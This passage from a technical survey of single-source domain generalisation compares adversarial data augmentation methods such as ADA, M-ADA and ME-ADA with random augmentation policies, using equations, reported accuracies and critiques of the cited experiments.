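4. Repeat the first three steps $K$ times, then train on the enlarged dataset until the end.

In the second step, the program updates an image $x$ that started at $x_0$ by

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \Big\{ \ell(\theta;(x,y)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|z(x)-z(x_0)\|_2^2 \Big\},$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer and $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty has no effect on the first update, because the image has not moved yet and the squared distance is flat at zero. From the second update on, it pulls the features back towards their starting point, more strongly for a larger $\gamma$.

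In the digit experiment, each round has 100 training steps on batches of 32 images, followed by a search that takes 15 uphill steps per image. The first search therefore begins when the network has seen at most 3,200 of the 10,000 MNIST digits. Starting this early may help, because the search hardly changes digits that the network already classifies with near certainty.

Later rounds can start from images altered in earlier rounds, so the distance from the original data can build up. Volpi and colleagues describe this as solving the DRO problem for a small radius at a time. After three rounds, the dataset contains 40,000 images, including the 10,000 originals.

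Training on the altered images lowers the robust surrogate loss $\phi_\gamma$, the quantity that the dual formulation assigns to each example. Under suitable conditions, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y)) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta;(x^\star,y)),$$

where $x^\star$ is the worst-case image. The image itself depends on $\theta$, but it sits at a maximum, where a small shift changes nothing to first order. The program can therefore treat $x^\star$ as an ordinary training image.

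The equation is exact only if the distance does not depend on $\theta$. In ADA the distance does depend on $\theta$, because it is computed from the features of the network being trained, so the exact gradient has a further term that ADA leaves out. Images from the first round also stay in the dataset as the network changes, even though they may no longer be its worst cases. Volpi and colleagues call the procedure heuristic.

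### Distance between features and fixed labels

ADA measures distance between features so that a change such as adding colour to a grey image can count as a small one. Volpi and colleagues also tried measuring distance between pixels, with one round and $\gamma = 10^4$, and the feature distance gave better accuracy on unseen domains.

Measuring distance between features also creates a difficulty. The loss depends on the image only through these features, so any change that raises the loss must also move the features and incur the penalty. Recolouring a digit incurs no penalty if the network already ignores colour, but the network then learns nothing from the new image. A coloured background would be a useful example for a network that relies on a black one, but it would incur a large penalty.

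The infinite cost of changing a label rules out a trivial solution. With a finite cost, the easiest way to raise the loss on a seven might be to leave the image alone and relabel it "one". The network would then train on wrong labels. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) uses the same cost and simply assumes that the image's true label also stays the same if the steps are small enough.

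### Choosing among models with different penalties

Because the developer cannot know the right penalty in advance, Volpi and colleagues train seven networks, with $\gamma = 1, 10^{-1}, \ldots, 10^{-6}$. For each test image, the program uses the prediction of the most confident network. If one network gives the digit 7 a probability of 60% and another gives the digit 1 a probability of 85%, the program answers 1.

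The idea comes from earlier evidence that classifiers tend to be less confident on images unlike their training data, so high confidence might indicate that a network trained on images similar to the test image. But a network can also be confidently wrong, and training on altered images may change how confidence relates to accuracy. The rule is also hard to apply to tasks that need a prediction for every pixel.

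Volpi and colleagues compared this ensemble with seven ERM networks that differed only in their random starting weights, to check that the gain did not come merely from combining seven networks. The ADA ensemble did better on the three digit collections that differ most from MNIST. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) reported in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* that the ensemble averaged 55.8% over all four test collections, while a single ADA network averaged 54.6%. So most of ADA's gain over ERM does not depend on the ensemble.

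### Results on digits and driving scenes

In the digit experiment, Volpi and colleagues varied both the penalty and the number of rounds. With four rounds, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 |
| ADA, $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ | 32.8 | 58.8 | 44.3 |
| ADA, $\gamma = 1$ | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 |
| ADA, $\gamma = 10^4$ | 34.0 | 57.9 | 44.3 |

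ADA gained about 3 to 6 points on every collection except USPS, which resembles MNIST and where it lost a little. More rounds helped, raising accuracy on SVHN, averaged over all eleven penalties, from 29.6% after one round to 33.1% after four.

Varying the penalty $\gamma$ over ten orders of magnitude made almost no difference. This is convenient for a developer who cannot tune it, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. At $\gamma = 10^4$, the worst-case images should be nearly identical to the originals, and accuracy should be close to that of ERM. A possible explanation is that the search does not find the maximum. With a step size of 1 and such a large penalty, the pull back towards the original image can overshoot it and leave the image further away than before. When $\gamma$ is very small, the penalty is too weak to matter in 15 steps. The results are therefore weak evidence about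 which radius is best.

The other baselines were dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and ridge regularisation. ADA beat dropout on the same three collections, and ADA combined with ridge beat ridge alone. An appendix compares ADA with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled images from the target domain. ADDA was far better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but ADA was better on SYN even when ADDA had many SYN images. None of the baselines used standard augmentation, so the experiment shows that adding worst-case images is better than adding none, but not that it is better than adding random rotations or colour changes.

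The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated driving scenes. The task was to assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The score was mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Volpi and colleagues trained each network on 900 images from one location and one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested it in two other locations under five conditions. They used one round and $\gamma = 1$.

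ADA scored higher than ERM in all 50 tests of networks trained on highway scenes. The gain was largest for night scenes, where the average rose from 13.1 to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the ERM network's strong bias towards dark scenery. But for networks trained on a New York-like city in spring, ADA scored lower in nine of the ten tests, and the average fell from 20.2 to 17.9.

Qiao and colleagues later repeated part of this comparison and found smaller gains. For highway scenes in spring, their ERM network scored 35.0 and ADA 36.9, compared with averages of 16.0 and 23.3 in the original experiment. On digits, ADA's gain was also smaller where ERM scored higher. It averaged 5.3 points in Qiao and colleagues' comparison, where ERM scored 49.3%, and 2.6 points in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues,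 2020), where ERM scored 52.9%. ADA probably helps on these tasks, but part of its reported advantage seems to come from weak baselines.

### Pushing examples further from the source

Qiao and colleagues argue that ADA's penalty on feature distance keeps the new images too close to the old ones. Their method, M-ADA, adds a term that rewards an image for looking unlike the training data. To measure this, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. For digits, it compresses 3,072 pixel values into 20 numbers. An autoencoder trained on MNIST reconstructs MNIST digits well and unfamiliar images badly, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an image is. The uphill search then maximises

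$$\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|z(x)-z(x_0)\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x - V(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $V(x)$ is the reconstruction. The second term pulls the image back in feature space, while the third pushes it away in pixel space. In terms of DRO, the ambiguity set is no longer a ball. It contains distributions within a maximum distance in features and beyond a minimum distance in pixels. After each round, the program retrains the autoencoder on the new images.

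M-ADA also replaces the ensemble with a single network and meta-learning. The program first takes a trial step on the original images, which gives parameters $\hat\theta$. It then measures the loss of $\hat\theta$ on the altered images from every round so far, and updates the real parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; S) + \sum_{k} \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta; S_k^+),$$

where $S$ is the original dataset and $S_k^+$ the images from round $k$. This favours parameters from which a step on MNIST also improves accuracy on the altered digits.

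Qiao and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured the average accuracy on the four digit collections:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 49.3 |
| ADA | 54.6 |
| M-ADA without the autoencoder term | 55.4 |
| M-ADA without meta-learning | 58.6 |
| M-ADA without the feature penalty | 58.7 |
| M-ADA | 59.5 |

The autoencoder term accounts for most of the improvement over ADA. It also raised the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered images from 0.032 to 0.078. The feature penalty keeps the altered images near the training data, as DRO requires, but removing it lowered performance by only 0.8 points. On this benchmark, moving images away from the training data seems to matter more than keeping them within a particular radius.

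However, accuracy peaked at three rounds and then fell, whereas ADA was still improving at four. Peng and colleagues explain that the images move further with each round and may eventually stop matching their labels. Their revised method drops the autoencoder, adds learned random noise to the network's hidden features, and mixes the original features with the altered ones. ADA assumes that an altered image keeps its label with full certainty, but the revised method softens the labels, so that an altered seven might count as 90% seven and 10% other digits. The revised method raised average accuracy by another 1.8%.

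### Searching for images that leave the model unsure

Zhao and colleagues agree that ADA's search doesn't produce large enough shifts, but they propose a simpler change. Their method, ME-ADA, adds the entropy of the network's prediction to the quantity that the search maximises:

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y)) + \beta\, h(\theta;x) - \gamma\, c_\theta(x,x_0), \qquad h(\theta;x) = -\sum_j p_j(\theta;x)\log p_j(\theta;x).$$

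Here $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$, and $c_\theta$ is the feature distance. Zhao and colleagues note that the extra term takes one line of code.

The entropy term changes which images count as worst. Suppose the network gives one altered image of a seven a probability of 99% for "one" and 1% for "seven". The loss is 4.6 and the entropy is 0.06. For another altered seven, it gives every digit 10%, so the loss and the entropy are both 2.3. Ignoring the distance term, ADA ranks the first image higher because its loss is larger. ME-ADA adds $\beta$ times the entropy to the loss. With $\beta = 10$, the value in the digit experiment, the totals are 5.2 and 25.3, so ME-ADA ranks the second image much higher. The network therefore trains on more images for which its predictions are uncertain and fewer for which they are confident but wrong.

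Zhao and colleagues derive the term from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should keep only the information about its input that it needs for the prediction. They reason that images which the network cannot compress well are probably far from its training data. The search should therefore maximise the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between the image $X$ and its features $Z$, which is too hard to compute directly. But the predicted label $\hat Y$ depends on the image only through the features, so

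$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; I(X;\hat Y) = H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y \mid X).$$

If the network always gives the same label to the same image, the last term is zero and only $H(\hat Y)$, the entropy of the predicted labels, remains. Zhao and colleagues estimate this entropy by averaging $h$ over the images.

This last step has a gap, because raising $h$ need not raise the mutual information. If $\hat Y$ is a single fixed label for each image, the entropy of each prediction is zero. If $\hat Y$ is a random draw from the predicted probabilities, the average of $h$ equals $H(\hat Y \mid X)$, which is subtracted in the mutual information. The simpler motive, to train on images the network is unsure about, does not depend on this derivation.

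The entropy term improved accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. On the four collections of digits, ME-ADA averaged 58.7%, against 55.5% for ADA. On CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, ME-ADA reached 80.5%, ADA 75.1% and ordinary training 71.0%, averaged over four network designs. The benefit is less clear when the style of the images changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on one PACS domain at a time in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, and ME-ADA averaged 60.2%, ADA 61.1% and ERM 57.8%. ME-ADA also applies to fewer problems than ADA, because Zhao and colleagues have no version of the entropy term for regression.

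### Changing the network or the optimiser

Two further successors keep the altered images and change how the network learns from them. *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals by their mean and spread. At test time, standard layers reuse averages from training, which may not fit a new domain. Fan and colleagues instead train small networks to compute suitable values from each image. Adding this to existing worst-case methods improved average accuracy by 1.6% on Digits, 2.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 6.3% on PACS.

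Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the learning rate, the size of each training step. They use the Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the study of chaos of how quickly two nearly identical systems drift apart. Here the two systems are copies of the network whose parameters differ by a tiny amount $\delta_0$. If the difference after $t$ steps is $\delta_t$, the exponent for large $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|}.$$

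The copies converge when the exponent is negative and diverge when it is positive. Zhang and colleagues want a value just below zero, where they expect training to be stable but still able to explore many parameter settings. Their rule lowers the learning rate whenever the exponent rises and otherwise leaves the rate unchanged.

The learning rate also affects the exponent. In the simplest case, with one parameter and a loss of constant curvature, each step multiplies the difference by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. If that product is 0.1, the exponent is $\ln 0.9$, or about −0.105. Halving the learning rate raises it to about −0.051. A cut can therefore raise the exponent and trigger another cut. The rule may act partly as learning-rate decay, a common training technique.

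Adding the rule to ADA raised average accuracy by 0.5 points on PACS and by 5.2 points on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. For ME-ADA, the gains were 2.3 and 7.0 points. ADA's gain on PACS is too small to mean much, because its score without the rule differs far more between Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. When the training images are photographs, ADA scored 52.4% in their main comparison but 40.7% as the baseline in their test of the rule. Their best results come from applying the rule to Zheng and colleagues' search over standard transformations, so those results are not evidence for altering pixels.

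### Local perturbations and new styles

The most common objection to this work is that gradient steps on pixels do not produce new styles. *Domain Generalization*, a 2021 survey, describes the criticism that such perturbations were originally meant to be invisible, while real changes of domain are "much more complicated than salt-and-pepper noise". *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* repeats the objection in 2026, arguing that these methods cannot reach an arbitrary style far from the training data.

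The search probably won't turn an MNIST seven into a photograph of a house number, because each step changes a pixel according to that pixel's own effect on the loss. Hundreds of pixels would have to change together to form a wall with consistent colour, texture and lighting. Neither the loss nor the penalty favours such a coordinated change over a scattered one with the same effect on the features.

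Researchers who extended ADA largely accept this criticism and move the images further from the source domain. This worked on digits, where Qiao and colleagues measured SVHN accuracy of 35.5% for ADA and 42.6% for M-ADA. But moving images further does not guarantee that they cover the next domain better. The error of M-ADA's autoencoder rises for any unfamiliar image, whether it shows a house front or random speckles. Zheng and colleagues object that generative models trained on the source domain produce images whose style is still related to it. This objection does not quite apply to M-ADA, whose autoencoder only scores images rather than generating them, but the autoencoder has no information about other styles either.

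Results on individual corruptions are roughly what one would expect if the search mostly alters fine detail. Zhao and colleagues report that ME-ADA's largest gains, of about 25%, were on three kinds of noise and on glass blur, which all affect fine detail. Accuracy fell slightly for fog, brightness and contrast, which change the whole image smoothly. Similarly, in Qiao and colleagues' test at the highest severity, M-ADA's accuracy was 25 points above ERM's for shot noise but only 3 points above for fog.

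The criticism fits ADA less well, because training on its images does not simply make the network resistant to speckles. In the same test, ADA's accuracy on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, was 22.3%, below ERM's 25.7%. On frost, ADA's accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 61.6% for ERM.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on DomainNet, models were trained on photographs, as is usual, and tested on other styles. Average accuracy was 23.8% for ERM, 24.3% for ADA and 24.6% for ME-ADA. These small gains suggest that the altered photographs had little in common with the new styles.

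Heidari and colleagues compare most single-source methods, including those that use hand-chosen transformations, to a lottery, because a model does well on domains that happen to resemble its augmented data and poorly on the rest. If they are right, the underlying problem is the lack of information about the next domain, and replacing the gradient search with random changes helps only if a person's choice of transformations supplies some of that information.

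## The case for standard augmentation

Standard augmentation uses a person's knowledge of which changes leave a label correct, which the training images and the model's loss do not contain. Müller and Hutter (2021) note in *TrivialAugment* that a model trained on such changes learns to generalise as people would expect. For example, a developer who includes recolouring among the transformations adds the fact that a digit keeps its label when its colour changes, which 10,000 white-on-black images cannot show.

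This knowledge makes large changes safe. Inverting the colours of an MNIST seven changes nearly all of its 3,072 pixel values by 1. Half the squared distance between the original and the inverted image is about 1,536, roughly 26 times the figure for erasing the digit's top stroke. A pixel search allowed to move that far could destroy the digit, but the random program can't, because it changes all the pixels by the same rule. Inversion also needs only one subtraction per pixel, while each of ADA's 15 uphill steps requires a forward and backward pass through the network.

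Standard augmentation also does not depend on the current model's errors. ADA hardly moves a digit that the network already classifies with near certainty, even if that classification relies on the black background. A random program recolours that digit as often as any other.

The person's knowledge must suit the data. Müller and Hutter found that always applying the strongest setting gave the best accuracy on house numbers. They suggest this is because most of the transformations change colours, and a house number is usually still valid in drastically different colours. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the same choice lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 83.0%.

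### An average instead of a maximum

Let $Q$ be the distribution from which the program draws a transformation $T$. Standard augmentation then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(T(x_i),y_i))\big],$$

while worst-case augmentation aims for

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_x \big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_i)) - \gamma\, c\big((x,y_i),(x_i,y_i)\big)\big\}.$$

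The distribution $Q$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the program can draw one transformation per image and train on the result. Over many draws, the gradients average to the gradient of the first objective. The second objective requires a new search whenever the model changes.

Mistakes in the list of transformations do less harm when training minimises the average loss than when it minimises the highest loss. Suppose that 1% of the altered images are unrecognisable and have a loss of 5. They add only 0.05 to the average loss, but a search for the highest loss over the same transformations would tend to select them, because the model can't classify them. Averaging is a weakness, however, if the 1% are legitimate images. The next domain might consist entirely of images like them, and a model could have a low average loss while failing on all of them.

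### Vicinal risk

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, provide a theory for this kind of averaging. ERM treats the data distribution as a set of isolated points, one for each training example. Vicinal risk minimisation spreads each point over its neighbourhood, or vicinity:

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \int \ell(f(x),y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x),$$

where $P_{x_i}$ is a distribution around example $x_i$. If $P_{x_i}$ puts all its probability on $x_i$, the formula gives ERM. If it is a bell curve with the same width in every direction, the formula describes training with random noise. Rotated or translated copies correspond to a vicinity stretched along the direction in which rotation or translation moves the image.

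When a straight boundary can separate two classes, averaging over noise gives a worst-case solution as the noise shrinks towards zero. The best linear classifier approaches the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. With that boundary, training examples can move farther than with any other straight boundary before one is misclassified. Chapelle and colleagues credit the proof to Tong and Koller. Tiny noise causes errors almost only among the examples closest to the boundary, so those examples determine its position. With wider noise, every example affects the boundary.

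The theory supports small changes to the training images better than large ones. Chapelle and colleagues treat the spread-out distribution as an improved estimate of the one that produced the training data. Adding slightly tilted digits may well improve an estimate of the MNIST distribution, but adding digits in random colours makes it worse. Recolouring makes sense only as preparation for some other domain, and a developer can't work out which one from the formula.

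### Small noise as a smoothness penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, calculated what small noise does to training. Consider a network with one output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and the loss $\tfrac12(y(x)-t)^2$. The program adds noise $\xi$ to each input, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in every coordinate, independently of the others. Expanding the output around $x$ and averaging over the noise gives

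$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\tfrac12(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx \tfrac12(y(x)-t)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big[\|\nabla_x y\|_2^2 + (y(x)-t)\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_j^2}\Big].$$

Terms proportional to $\xi$ disappear, because a step in one direction is as likely as a step in the opposite direction. Bishop then shows that the last term hardly affects the solution. At the minimum, $y(x)$ lies close to the average target for that input, so the differences $y(x)-t$ nearly cancel. What remains is the ordinary loss plus

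$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla_x y\|_2^2,$$

a penalty on outputs that change steeply with the input. The result requires small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to approach the average target. For a linear model with squared error, Chapelle and colleagues obtain ridge regression.

Worst-case training with a large $\gamma$ also adds a gradient penalty, but on the gradient of the loss instead of the output. For squared error, the gradient of the loss is $(y-t)\nabla_x y$, so if the cost is measured between inputs, the two penalties are

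$$\text{noise: } \frac{\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla_x y\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \frac{1}{2\gamma}(y-t)^2\|\nabla_x y\|_2^2.$$

Noise penalises a steep output even where the prediction is exactly right, and the worst-case penalty is zero there.

The contrast is weaker for classification. Bishop's formula for cross-entropy with two classes implies a noise penalty proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The worst-case penalty is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Both factors multiply the squared gradient of the score that the network converts into a probability. At $p = 0.99$ the noise factor is 0.0099 and the worst-case factor is 0.0001, while at $p = 0.1$ they are 0.09 and 0.81. Noise therefore has most effect on examples the model is unsure about, and the worst-case penalty has most effect on those it gets wrong. Neither has much effect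 on a digit that the model classifies correctly with near certainty, so small noise shares this limitation with ADA. Larger changes such as recolouring can avoid it, because the model may no longer be certain about the changed digit.

The penalty describes an average over all possible noise, and a program can only approximate that average by sampling. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) notes that training with noise therefore needs many more presentations of the examples. Bishop suggests minimising the penalty directly instead.

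### Noise on the three points

The earlier example with points at 0, 1 and 2 and a loss of $x^2/2$ makes it possible to compare noise with the worst case at equal cost. The worst case at $\gamma = 3$ had an average cost of 0.208. Random noise has the same average cost if its variance is 0.417, because the cost is half the squared distance. For a point at $x$, the average loss under this noise is

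$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12(x+\xi)^2\big] = \tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] = \tfrac12 x^2 + 0.208.$$

Noise raises the mean loss from 0.833 to 1.042, while the worst case raises it to 1.875. The increase from noise is only a fifth as large because steps to the left lower the loss almost as much as steps to the right raise it, leaving only the effect of curvature. The ratio grows as the movement shrinks, and at $\gamma = 10$ the worst case raises the loss 19 times as much as noise of equal cost. It can be larger still for images, since random noise on 3,072 pixel values has on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length along the gradient.

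So the search is much more efficient at raising the loss, as it must be by definition, but its examples are not necessarily better preparation for a new domain. Its worst-case examples do not reach a domain of points near −5. Noise with a variance of 0.417 practically never does either, because −5 is almost eight standard deviations from the nearest training point.

Standard augmentation also does not have to have equal cost. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 has 60 times the cost, but it moves about one in ten copies of the point at 0 to between −6 and −4. The other copies land elsewhere, so much of the training uses irrelevant examples. Whether such large movements are allowed depends on the labels, which the example leaves out. Pixel noise that large would make a digit unreadable, but inverting its colours would not.

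### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

Random policies became popular partly as a reaction to learned ones. The earlier AutoAugment used reinforcement learning to choose combinations of transformations, which, according to Müller and Hutter, took more than half a year of computing time on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced that search with two numbers, $N$ and $M$. For each image, the program draws $N$ transformations from a list of 14, with equal probability, and applies them in sequence at a shared strength $M$. The list includes rotation, shearing, shifting, changes of brightness and colour, solarising, which inverts all pixels above a certain brightness, and an option that leaves the image unchanged. With $N = 2$, there are $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences. On a scale where $M = 10$ means a rotation of 30 degrees, $M = 5$ means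 a rotation of 15 degrees.

The developer still has to find good values of $N$ and $M$. Cubuk and colleagues found that the best strength rises with the size of both the network and the training set. The effect of training set size surprised them, because small datasets usually need more regularisation. They suggest that strong distortions may leave too little signal when there are few examples.

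TrivialAugment removes both settings. For each image, it draws one transformation and one strength, an integer from 0 to 30, and applies the transformation at that strength. The altered dataset is therefore an even mixture of 14 datasets, one for each transformation.

In its wide version, rotations reach 135 degrees and shifts reach 32 pixels. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so the largest shift moves the whole picture out of the frame. This happens to about one copy in 200, but the wide version still reached 97.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.0% for simple flips and crops. This illustrates how a few useless images do little harm when training minimises the average loss.

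Müller and Hutter also compared TrivialAugment with Adversarial AutoAugment, which learns to prefer transformations on which the model does badly. With the same network and training set-up, TrivialAugment's random choice scored 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and the adversarial policy scored 98.1%. On CIFAR-100 they scored 84.6% and 84.5%, and neither difference is large enough to favour one method. However, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so these scores do not show which method is better for an unseen domain. Müller and Hutter recommend TrivialAugment only for image classification, because object detection needed additional tuning.

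### AugMix

Applying many transformations in a row can make an image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, obtain variety by blending several short sequences instead:

1. Draw three chains of one to three transformations each, and apply each chain to the original image.
2. Blend the three results with random weights that sum to 1.
3. Blend that mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.

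For example, the three chains might receive weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original image a weight of 0.4. The final image is then 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two altered versions of each image and minimises

$$\ell(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|m] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|m] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|m]\big),$$

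where $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's predictions for the three versions and $m$ is their average. The first term uses the label only for the original image. The second, called a consistency loss, asks the model to give similar predictions for all three. An altered image that is hard to recognise can therefore pull the predictions towards uncertainty, but the program never trains on it with a fixed label.

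To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded transformations that overlap with the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix had an average error of 12.5%, compared with 27.2% for adversarial training against very small perturbations. That baseline differs from ADA, which allows larger changes. AugMix also uses a consistency loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its random images.

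### Random convolutions

Whereas the policies above rely on a list of named transformations, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, rely on a single assumption, that an object's shape determines its label and its texture and colour do not. Their program draws a filter size $k$ from 1, 3, 5 and 7, then fills the filter with random weights of mean zero and variance $1/(3k^2)$, a variance that keeps the overall contrast roughly constant. Each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the colours in the surrounding $k$-by-$k$ square.

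The program uses the same filter across the whole image, so patches that looked alike before filtering still look alike, which preserves outlines. A filter of size 1 only remaps colours, while one of size 7 also scrambles details smaller than about seven pixels. A milder variant blends the filtered image with the original.

This is close to the change the digit benchmark requires. Xu and colleagues found that applying size-1 filters to a tenth of the images raised average accuracy on the four unseen collections from 53.5% to 69.2%. The assumption fails on tasks where texture matters, such as telling apart closely related species, and Xu and colleagues warn that their method may reduce accuracy on them.

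Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, found that large filters often destroy the image's content. They instead apply a small random filter several times. Three passes with a 3-by-3 filter cover the same area as one pass with a 7-by-7 filter, but give more weight to pixels near the centre. In one dimension, if the small filter's weights are equal, the combined filter's weights are proportional to 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1.

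Choi and colleagues use the same weights in every pass, because a new set each time combines too many different distortions. They also vary the contrast at random and make small random shifts in the positions from which the filter reads. Neighbouring shifts are similar, so the image bends smoothly instead of breaking up.

### Do diverse changes make a model forget?

Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that the diversity of random augmentation is also a weakness. Two altered versions of the same image can produce gradients that pull the parameters in opposite directions, so learning from one version can erase what the model learned from the other. Cho and Chunara call such pairs evil twins. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

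Their argument begins with entropy. Choosing among $n$ transformations with equal probability gives an entropy of $\log n$, the maximum, and any method that favours some transformations has less. They then write an altered image as $x + \delta$ and approximate its gradient by

$$g_{T(x)} \approx g_x + M\delta,$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient for the original image and $M$ describes how the gradient changes with the input. The more $\delta$ varies, the less the two gradients align on average.

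There is a gap between the two steps, because entropy measures how evenly a method chooses among transformations, while the second step depends on how large the changes are. A method that always picked the most extreme rotation would have zero entropy but a large $\delta$. The approximation also implies that the average inner product of the two gradients is $\|g_x\|_2^2$, which is positive, so the gradients still partly agree on average.

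In their experiment, Cho and Chunara trained a model on MNIST digits rotated clockwise by 45 degrees and then retrained it on digits at a different angle. Forgetting is the resulting drop in accuracy on the first rotation:

| Difference in angle | Share of gradient signs that disagree | Accuracy on the first rotation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.261 | 98.7% | 0.0013 |
| 30° | 0.306 | 92.1% | 0.0668 |
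| 60° | 0.337 | 53.2% | 0.4557 |
| 90° | 0.341 | 25.2% | 0.7365 |

The forgetting is severe, but the model trained on the two rotations one after the other. Ordinary random augmentation draws new angles throughout training, so the model keeps training on both. The experiment instead shows what happens when one rotation disappears from the data. The gradient signs are also a poor guide to how much the model forgets. Between 60 and 90 degrees, the share of signs that disagree hardly changes, while forgetting rises by more than half.

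Their remedy is to average the model's weights with a snapshot from $k$ training steps earlier. The program finds the 80% of weights that have changed most since the snapshot and replaces each with the mean of its old and new values:

$$\theta \leftarrow m \odot \frac{\theta+\theta_s}{2} + (1-m)\odot\theta,$$

where $\theta_s$ is the snapshot, $m$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This raised the average accuracy of random augmentation from 49.5% to 58.4% on PACS and from 71.8% to 78.9% on Digits.

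Averaging clearly helps, but it may do so by smoothing out the randomness of training rather than by preventing forgetting. If forgetting mainly affected the weights that change most, averaging only those weights should work much better than averaging all of them. Yet averaging all the weights gave 57.0% on PACS and 77.8% on Digits, which is most of the gain from selective averaging. (The headings for the two benchmarks appear to be swapped in that table.)

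### Averaging over the course of training

Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) observe in *PEER pressure* that when a model trains on augmented images, its accuracy on unseen domains rises and falls between epochs (full passes through the data). The developer has no data from those domains, so can't tell when to stop training.

Measurements by Cho and colleagues count against the idea that random changes are especially harmful. On Digits, the variance of unseen-domain accuracy during training was 1.52 for random augmentation and 2.99 for PDEN, which learns its augmentations adversarially. Random augmentation also had lower variance than PDEN on the other three benchmarks. On SVHN, even ERM had higher variance (4.76) than random augmentation (2.51). Fluctuation is only an indirect sign of forgetting, but Cho and colleagues attribute it mainly to forgetting.

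The PEER method uses two copies of the network, a proxy model and a main model. The proxy trains on randomly augmented images. Every ten epochs, the program saves the proxy's weights, sets the main model's weights to the average of all those saved so far, and draws a new augmentation strength. An additional loss keeps the proxy's features for an augmented image similar to the main model's features for the original. This keeps the saved networks similar enough to average, since the average of two very different networks can perform worse than either.

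Removing one part at a time shows where the gain comes from:

| Version | PACS (%) | Digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEER without augmentation | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| PEER without weight averaging | 55.3 | 74.5 |
| PEER without the feature loss | 53.5 | 80.7 |
| PEER | 59.4 | 81.1 |

Random augmentation contributes the most on both Digits and PACS. The feature loss matters on PACS but adds only 0.4 points on Digits. PEER reduced the fluctuation only modestly, with the variance falling from 1.52 to 1.36 on Digits and from 4.02 to 3.59 on PACS.

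How much averaging helps is uncertain. On PACS with the same network design, plain random augmentation scored 55.6% in the PEER experiments and 49.5% in Cho and Chunara's. PEER improved on its baseline by 3.8 points, while Cho and Chunara's remedy improved on their lower baseline by 8.9 points. Cho and colleagues also tuned PEER's settings on test data from the target domains, which a developer facing an unseen domain could not do. In a separate check, they selected models by accuracy on held-out photographs from the source domain. PEER averaged 57.5% on the other PACS domains in that check, compared with 48.8% for random augmentation and 43.5% for ERM.

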